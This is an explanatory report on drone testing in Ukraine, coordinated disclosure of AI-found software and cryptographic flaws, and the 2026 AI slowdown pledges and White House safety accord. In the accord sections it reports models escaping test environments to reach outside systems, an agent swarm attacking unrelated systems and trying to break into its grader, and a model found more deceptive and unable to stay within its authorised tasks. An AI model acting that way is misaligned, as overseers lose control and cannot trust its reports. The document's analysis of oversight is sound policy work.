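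Jamming causes many drone failures, though nobody has published a reliable count. CSIS reports that AI software for navigation and targeting raised the success rate of cheap drones from about 20% to as much as 70%. A unit uses an average of five drones per success at the lower rate and fewer than two at the higher rate. Jamming accounts for only some of the difference, because the software also compensates for operators' stress and lack of skill.

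Even less is known about handling accidents. Fedorov's complaint about soldiers repairing drones in the trenches suggests one source of danger, since they are finishing a manufacturer's work near explosives and under fire. The manufacturer may also never learn about faults that soldiers fix themselves.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a particular military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Ukraine has been a party to the Protocol since 1990, and Article 36 makes no exception for wartime.

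The Protocol does not specify how to carry out the review, and it does not require an outside examiner or publication. Few states disclose their reviews.

AI guidance makes review harder. If an operator picks the target and the software only keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link, a person has still made the main decision. If the software picks the target, reviewers need to know how often it would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, in fog or at dusk as well as in good light. A software update could change that error rate, and CSIS's sources describe new capabilities appearing within weeks. Reviewers would have to examine each important update or set limits that every later version must meet.

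Ukrainian officials have not widely publicised the results of any such review of their AI-guided drones. The five documents that a manufacturer submits for approval do not include a legal opinion, although the ministry could obtain one separately. CSIS found no Ukrainian restrictions on developing or deploying AI for defence. The general laws of war still apply to these drones, but it is hard for a commander to apply them without knowing what mistakes the software tends to make.

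### Can soldiers' feedback replace testing?

Supporters of the Ukrainian system argue that rapid feedback is itself a safeguard. Chatham House's *What Ukraine can teach Europe and the world about innovation* (2025) says real-time reports from the front have helped developers test and refine new technology at record speed. The Atlantic Council's *What Ukraine’s wartime tech ecosystem can teach the rest of the world* says that systems that could not survive the war failed quickly.

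There is a strong argument for combat testing as a way to make drones effective. Russian forces change their jamming methods so fast that a drone could pass a six-month trial against methods they no longer use. Combat testing also suits a small drone better than it suited the B-29, because the drone carries no crew and its maker can change the next batch.

Feedback is less useful for safety because it is good at finding only some kinds of fault. Suppose a firm delivers 3,000 drones before it changes the design.

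| How often the fault occurs | Expected cases in 3,000 drones | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 150 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

Soldiers would discover the most common fault within days but would probably never see the rarest, just as the COVID-19 vaccine trials missed rare side effects. These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that somebody recognises every fault that occurs. Makers cannot examine a drone that crashes behind enemy lines, and its operator may reasonably blame jamming.

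Frequent redesign is the system's great strength, but it makes rare faults harder to find because each version has a short history. More cooperation between rivals would help. If ten firms that used the same part pooled their reports, the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault would rise from 26% to 95%. In April 2026 the government began collecting feedback on how well equipment works. To find dangerous faults, officials would also need to record accidents and near misses, and to tell every firm that uses the part.

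Feedback also comes only after somebody has used the weapon. If the 1-in-20 fault made a drone miss, the army would lose some drones and perhaps a few opportunities, but if it made the drone dangerous to handle, soldiers could be hurt before anyone corrected it. So a quick bench test of whatever protects the crew is worth keeping even when range trials are dropped. The proximity fuze programme kept such tests while still mass-producing fuzes.

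The reports come from soldiers, who are not the only people a drone can harm. An operator knows whether the drone reached its target but may never learn that the people there were civilians. Units earn points for verified hits, which encourages them to document successes, but they get no similar reward for documenting mistakes.

Faults that take years to develop matter least for a drone that soldiers will fly next week. They matter more for artillery and stored ammunition, and they will matter for drones that Ukraine sells abroad. In July 2026 the government approved a procedure for granting export permits within 30 days to partner countries, described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*. The procedure covers products that have only been codified as well as those the army has fully adopted. A foreign buyer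 may store drones for years in a climate unlike Ukraine's, so it would be wise to run the long storage tests that Ukraine had no time for.

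## AI companies sharing dangerous security findings in 2026

Unlike Ukraine's drone makers, who have little reason to warn one another about faults, software companies routinely do so through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a security flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

The usual procedure for disclosing a software flaw has five safeguards. The finder notifies the software's maintainers privately. The two sides agree on a deadline, often about 90 days, after which the finder may publish even if there is no fix, so the maintainers can't simply ignore the report. The maintainers write and test a fix. They release it with a public advisory that tells users what to install. Outsiders can then examine the flaw and the fix. The PHP Foundation, in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), recommends keeping the discussion and the fix in one private place until the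 release, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it did not plan to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

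Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, some of which are rivals. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete in security. The list includes Google, which also trains AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but not OpenAI. The other six partners were the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Apple, Cisco, and the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

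The partners shared an AI model and some of what they learned from it, but kept their products separate and made their own repairs. Some had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model. The public got details only of flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Anthropic therefore delayed outside scrutiny but left outsiders a way to hold it to its claims.

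By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic said the main limit on progress had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them.

The small team of volunteers and contractors that maintains PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how tight that limit can be. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or about one real flaw and seven other reports a week. Maintainers who receive flaws faster than this must either let them wait while more people learn about them or check each fix less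 carefully.

The programme also favoured its members. JPMorganChase could search its own systems with the model, while banks outside the programme had no access to it. Anthropic chose the members and planned to charge them once they had used up $100 million in free credits. But many of the flaws were in widely used software, so a repair by one member protected outsiders too. Anthropic also widened access. It added about 150 organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it moved the members into a larger programme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join.

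### The PHP repairs of October

PHP's developers noticed the first signs of one dangerous fault in 2024, while fixing a problem found in their first outside security audit in years. Nobody could yet show that an attacker could use it. The security team worked out several possible repairs, but each had drawbacks. Because the team decided by consensus, the work stalled and restarted for months. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation called this delay "a structural failure".

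The longest deferral came before anyone was in a hurry. The developers had found the fault themselves, so no outside finder was holding them to a deadline.

Two rival AI companies helped change that. The Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in 2026, then joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Through the programme, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July and reported on 11 August that attackers could exploit the fault. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and another security firm, Wiz, sent a report on 24 August. The Foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority and eventually worked through weekends.

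The maintainers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, 72 days after the first reports. On the afternoon of 20 October, the catalogue numbers of two flaws due to be fixed began circulating online, so the team brought the release forward by a day. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), Daniel Scherzer, one of the maintainers, published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep.

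The leak shortened the 72-day private period by only one day, and the fix and the advisory still came out together. It caused more trouble for the people who had to install the fix. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

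More than one party seems to have broken the embargo, the agreement to keep quiet until the release. The PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, according to Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports do not withstand scrutiny. Separately, a forum user admitted to breaking the embargo without knowing it existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

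Lorenc's argument has some merit. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. That was three days before the catalogue numbers spread, so someone outside the group may already have known. But Chainguard's early fixes protected its own customers while giving attackers a hint about everyone else's systems.

The outcome was much better than many people had feared. By 30 October, Whittaker (2026) had reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Krazit (2026) wrote in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process was in some ways a model of cooperation between researchers and AI companies, until it broke down at the end.

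The disclosure of a different PHP flaw was handled worse. The flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Attackers therefore had about four weeks to study a critical flaw that had no official fix.

### A warning without details

A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is harder to repair than a flaw in a program, because no single maintainer can send out a fix. Every organisation that uses the method has to replace it, which can take years.

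Anthropic had previously published cryptographic research openly when it posed no danger to systems in use, as with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). On 30 November the company also published a theoretical attack on some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers read it and said the attack was not practical.

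Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, warned of something else.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use |
| 2 December | NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
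| 2 December | Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | They supported a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own researchers had made the discoveries |

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

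The NSA briefed the NCSC through classified channels. At least one other company learned something before the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, as saying "we were briefed on something". Everyone else got a warning to switch but had no way to tell which of their systems were affected.

The companies and the government still gave private notice and issued a public warning, but they postponed outside scrutiny without announcing a date for it. Replacement standards already existed, but many organisations had barely started switching to them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

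The two American notices of 2 December could both be right, although they seemed to contradict each other because only the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat". The NSA was advising the operators of the most sensitive US networks, whose data may need to stay secret for decades, much longer than a shopper's card number keeps its value. It pointed out that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

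*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity shares soared and even experts struggled to judge the danger. Anyone who knew about the warning in advance could have profited. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responded by reminding AI companies that they had promised in the White House accord to act responsibly.

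### What Britain confirmed

The NCSC gave the fullest outside confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on 3 December that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use but there was no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. He would not name the algorithms and said questions about the secrecy were "for NSA".

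The NCSC urged organisations to act but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, are giving themselves until mid-2027. The difference may be reasonable, since two young technology companies can replace their systems more easily than a hospital network or a power company can. But outsiders can't tell whether the companies are being especially careful or the British timetable is too slow.

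The statement of 5 December did not end the confusion. The next day, Johnson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government had made clear whether the discoveries weaken the affected standards or break them completely. He called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and thought the lack of detail had left room for increasingly dire rumours.

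### Is the secrecy justified?

Anthropic and OpenAI have a strong case for withholding the methods, because an attacker could use them at once, while defenders need months or years to switch. The companies also defend the research itself, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders more time and that stopping American research would not stop research elsewhere.

That last point also suggests that the secret may not last. Both companies found weaknesses within the same few months, just as Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP fault on the same day. Suppose ten other groups are capable of making the cryptographic discovery, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so in any given month. The chance that none of them has made it after m months is

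0.98^(10m)

This falls from 82% after one month to 24% by the middle of 2027 and less than one in 10,000 by the end of 2030. The 2% figure is invented, and better models would raise it. Even so, secrecy looks much more useful for protecting a switch that takes months than one that takes four years.

The drawback is that cryptographers cannot check the claim. How much checking they would need depends on the finding, as a cryptographer explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). If the finding is an attack that fully works, anyone can confirm it by running the code. If the finding only makes an attack somewhat faster, a computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to confirm that the proof is about the right question. Independent experts had read Anthropic's paper of 30 November, so they could say that it posed no practical danger, but they could only guess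 about the other discovery.

Cooperation between the two companies probably helped keep the methods secret. A company that makes a major discovery alone may want to publish before a rival takes the credit, and a joint statement removes that pressure, as the vaccine makers' joint pledge did in 2020. But rivals are good at finding errors in each other's claims, and the companies have not said whether they showed each other their results. If they did, and each tried to prove the other wrong, the public would have more reason to trust the findings.

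Hurrying the switch is also risky. The post-quantum standards are newer than the methods they replace, and Anthropic had just identified theoretical weaknesses in two of them in its paper of 30 November. Organisations that adopt the standards now are using them while some of the scrutiny is still under way. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's answer is to build systems whose operators can change algorithms easily, so that a mistake in the new mathematics does not cause another emergency.

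The public warning could have been more useful without revealing the methods. Officials could have explained on 2 December why the most sensitive networks were in greater danger than the public. Independent cryptographers could have examined the findings in confidence and reported how serious they were. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually take over this kind of security work.

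The companies could also have published hashes of their findings, as Anthropic did in April for the unrepaired flaws. The hashes would have let outsiders later check what each company knew in December 2026, but the joint statement contained none.

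## The AI slowdown pledges and White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, about two months before their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a much broader promise at the White House with Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chip maker Nvidia. The companies agreed to put their most capable models under new internal and outside checks. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged to slow their development of AI.

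The aircraft makers and vaccine companies cooperated to deliver something sooner, and some dropped safeguards in the rush. The AI companies said they were cooperating to give safeguards more time. That avoids the danger of rushing, but when a few rivals write their own safety rules, they may tell the public less, choose lenient auditors, delay binding laws, or protect themselves from competition.

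### Models that left the test

The US government's own check on new models was modest. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give the government access to a model before its release. The final order provided for 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft. In August the administration left the framework for these reviews unpublished, so outsiders could not tell what the reviewers would look for.

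In July, employees of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, petitioned for slower AI development. Meanwhile, several companies disclosed that their models had reached outside computer systems during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four such cases at Anthropic and others at Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites.

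The most alarming case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

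Testing an AI agent can be dangerous, as test flights of the B-29 were, because the agent may act on real systems if its test environment has a gap. A developer that hurries such a test may learn less about the model and also put outsiders at risk.

### Pledges to slow down, then a pause

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Amodei published his essay on 12 September.

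Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause damage that he put at hundreds of billions of dollars. The incident is better evidence for the narrower claim that developers could not yet reliably contain the models they were testing.

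His plan has three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
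3. Democratic governments try to reach similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm the result, not halting training. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

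OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Lau and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments.

On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks must therefore have started before the essay appeared.

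On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, which went further than Amodei had asked. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons described in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

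OpenAI held back a model after it failed a test the company had run. This was the clearest case that autumn of a company keeping a safeguard to its own disadvantage. OpenAI made the decision alone, though Anthropic's promise to slow down may have made waiting easier, much as the vaccine makers' joint pledge did in 2020.

### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, with a second page of signatures. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company instead of Altman.

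The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls. The last column below gives a hypothetical example of how each layer would deal with a model that tries to leave its test environment.

| Layer | Commitment | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them hacking | An alarm goes off and engineers cut the connection |
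| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The team tests the alarm and checks that engineers have closed the gap |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | The auditor repeats some of those tests |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure problems get fixed | Directors read the reports and press managers to finish the repair |

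The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord sets no penalties or deadlines and names no one to enforce it. It says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

Only the first of the four layers has to watch the models directly, so the layers are not four independent checks. A company might monitor its models for attempts to reach the internet but not for attempts to deceive testers. The internal team and the auditor could then both correctly report that the monitoring works as designed, and the board would receive two favourable reports about a model that deceives its testers. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could do more, since they would also assess the models and how the company trains them.

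The accord is also vaguer than the vaccine makers' pledge, which depended on the result of a large trial. The accord names no test that a model must pass before release, and no regulator like the FDA decides how much evidence is enough.

Trump told reporters that the models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI for harm. Those agencies could punish people who misused a model, but they would usually act after the damage, and the summer's incidents had begun inside the companies' own tests.

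### The hurried tests at OpenAI

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. According to Lau and colleagues, employees had warned of weak oversight of model testing, and executives had put the release schedule first. Duball writes that company emails seen by the newspaper showed that executives wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

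If the report is right, OpenAI shortened the tests and skipped some of the precautions around them. It was racing its rivals at the time and no pledge yet existed, so cooperation cannot have been the cause. Wright Aeronautical also cut its engine tests at Lockland with no rival involved. It is harder to say whether slower testing would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, but they were in the same race.

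OpenAI responded mostly through its decisions. It had paused training four days before the report appeared and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". In November the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

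The companies remained under financial pressure. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was preparing a share sale and told prospective investors that it could become worth more than $2 trillion, but also that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Who may audit, and who sees the result

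The accord calls for outside auditors without specifying who qualifies, what makes them independent, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is auditing. The other might agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never examines the main danger, and customers could still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

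Desai's criticism is sound, although she runs a company that sells such audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may perform them. Wright's Lockland plant kept its "A" rating after its capable head of inspection left, and an auditor's approval can likewise become unreliable unless someone checks the auditor. Desai suggests minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and an independent review of the auditors' work.

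Cooperation could make the problem worse. If each developer chooses its own auditors, a strict auditor that loses one customer may find another. If the few frontier developers agree on a common standard at their regular meetings, an auditor they all consider too strict may have no customers left. But a common standard would also make audits easier to compare, and a good one would stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors.

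California has begun to take part of this choice away from the companies. In early September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that created state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Hiring only certified evaluators would answer much of Desai's objection, but the accord has no such provision.

Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, which may keep the findings private. There is good reason to withhold some of them, because describing a gap in a company's defences could help an attacker. But if the public never sees the findings, it cannot tell a company with a clean audit from one whose directors are still debating a bad one.

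So far the public has learned about many incidents because companies disclosed them separately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did so in 2026, which made it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as one company's mistake. Companies that meet regularly could agree to publish more, in a common format, or to reveal less. The joint statement on cryptography in December is a small example of the latter, although the companies had a strong reason for secrecy in that case.

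A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would require a federal employee to attend every meeting and the companies to keep records, while the accord provides only that the companies will meet.

### A promise instead of a law

Those at the White House disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the solution and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

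A voluntary promise can weaken the case for a law because politicians can point to it as proof that nothing more is needed. The accord may make delay easier in this way, but Trump already opposed new rules and had called warnings about AI "a hoax" two weeks before the signing. Congress was also already deadlocked before the accord. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. OpenAI said in September that it would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risks, and Amodei later published an outline for a law.

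Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the signing that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger. Some liability already exists. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own. Florida has also tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

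Lawsuits can partly substitute for an enforcer, as the case against Cutter did after the polio vaccine disaster, but they are slow and uncertain. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws would apply to harm from chatbots. A company that cannot estimate what a failure would cost can only roughly judge how much to spend on preventing one.

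### The subscribers' lawsuit

Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A customer who pays the same monthly price for a product that improves more slowly gets less for the money, much as a buyer does when manufacturers agree to limit output.

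The Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors, according to Law360's report on the companies' bid for an antitrust exemption. Karpf (2026) raises a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

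Amodei's own essay gives the critics some support. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company that slows down alone may lose its lead, but it is more likely to keep it if its rivals slow down too. Amodei replied to doubts about Anthropic's motives in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says there that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though readers have to take most of that on trust.

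The "moat" charge applies to some of the proposed measures more than others. Expensive audits would burden a small developer more than they would Google, and Desai warns that smaller firms could be unable to take part. A limit on the most capable models would instead help smaller firms, at least at first, by letting them catch up while the leaders were held back.

The companies have disagreed in public about how much legal permission they need. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and compared their talks to safety cooperation among airlines. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. They can both be right because they were discussing different kinds of cooperation. Sharing reports of dangerous faults makes every airline safer without reducing the number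 of flights, while an agreed limit on AI progress is meant to hold back the product.

Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators raises less of a competition problem than a joint slowdown, because it does not depend on what anyone else does. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also rested on the company's own tests. Subscribers had to wait longer for a better model, but OpenAI had judged the one they missed unfit to release.

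### Did anything slow down?

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 17 November, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's newest model. The week before, Anthropic's model had set a record on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and was ahead of the earlier trend.

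So the pledges had not visibly slowed progress two months after Amodei's essay. They may have delayed some releases by a few weeks, which such an index would not show, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. A promise to slow down is hard to judge when nobody has said how fast progress would have been without it. The vaccine makers' pledge was easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had applied for authorisation before completing its trial.

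In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators, as it promised before the accord. This statement comes from the company being evaluated, so a report by the evaluators on what they asked to see, and whether Anthropic showed them, would be stronger evidence.

The same essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most capable AI. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A reader who thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does will want a lower speed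 limit.

### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

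A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over those two words, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Calculating it takes little computation, and it gives a single number for models that companies may use for very different things.

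Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

Kaplan thought perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models can predict text equally well even though one has had far more practice at carrying out long tasks. Kaplan also thought developers could easily game the measure, for example by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it less able to act.

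His other objection was that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much more capable with little effect on its perplexity, but it can also teach it to cheat for the reward. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to break into their own grader. A badly chosen limit could therefore lead companies to use riskier training methods.

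Companies could instead set limits using direct tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a defended network, but those tests become outdated quickly. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into the hardest network the institute had built. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model extra access at the start. Even so, a limit based on the April test would have needed replacing before the end of the year.

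## Legal routes and proposed terms for AI companies cooperating in a crisis

Before AI companies agree on a shared limit on, for example, perplexity or hacking ability, their lawyers have to decide whether the agreement is legal, and in a crisis they may have only days to do it. That depends mostly on what the companies plan to do together, because antitrust law treats a shared warning very differently from a joint decision to stop work.

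### From sharing a warning to stopping work

Sharing information about threats carries the least legal risk, because telling a rival how attackers got past a company's defences reveals little that would help either company set prices. AI companies have still been timid about it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of the group's worries is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Meserole said antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

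Testing a rival's models is somewhat riskier, because the testers may learn about a product before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit.

Companies could also pool staff or computing power to repair a fault. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that shared computing would help smaller developers run intensive safety tests. But engineers who work together can learn about the other company's costs and product plans. The companies can reduce this risk by limiting the work to the fault, much as the antibody makers limited their talks to factories and supplies in 2020.

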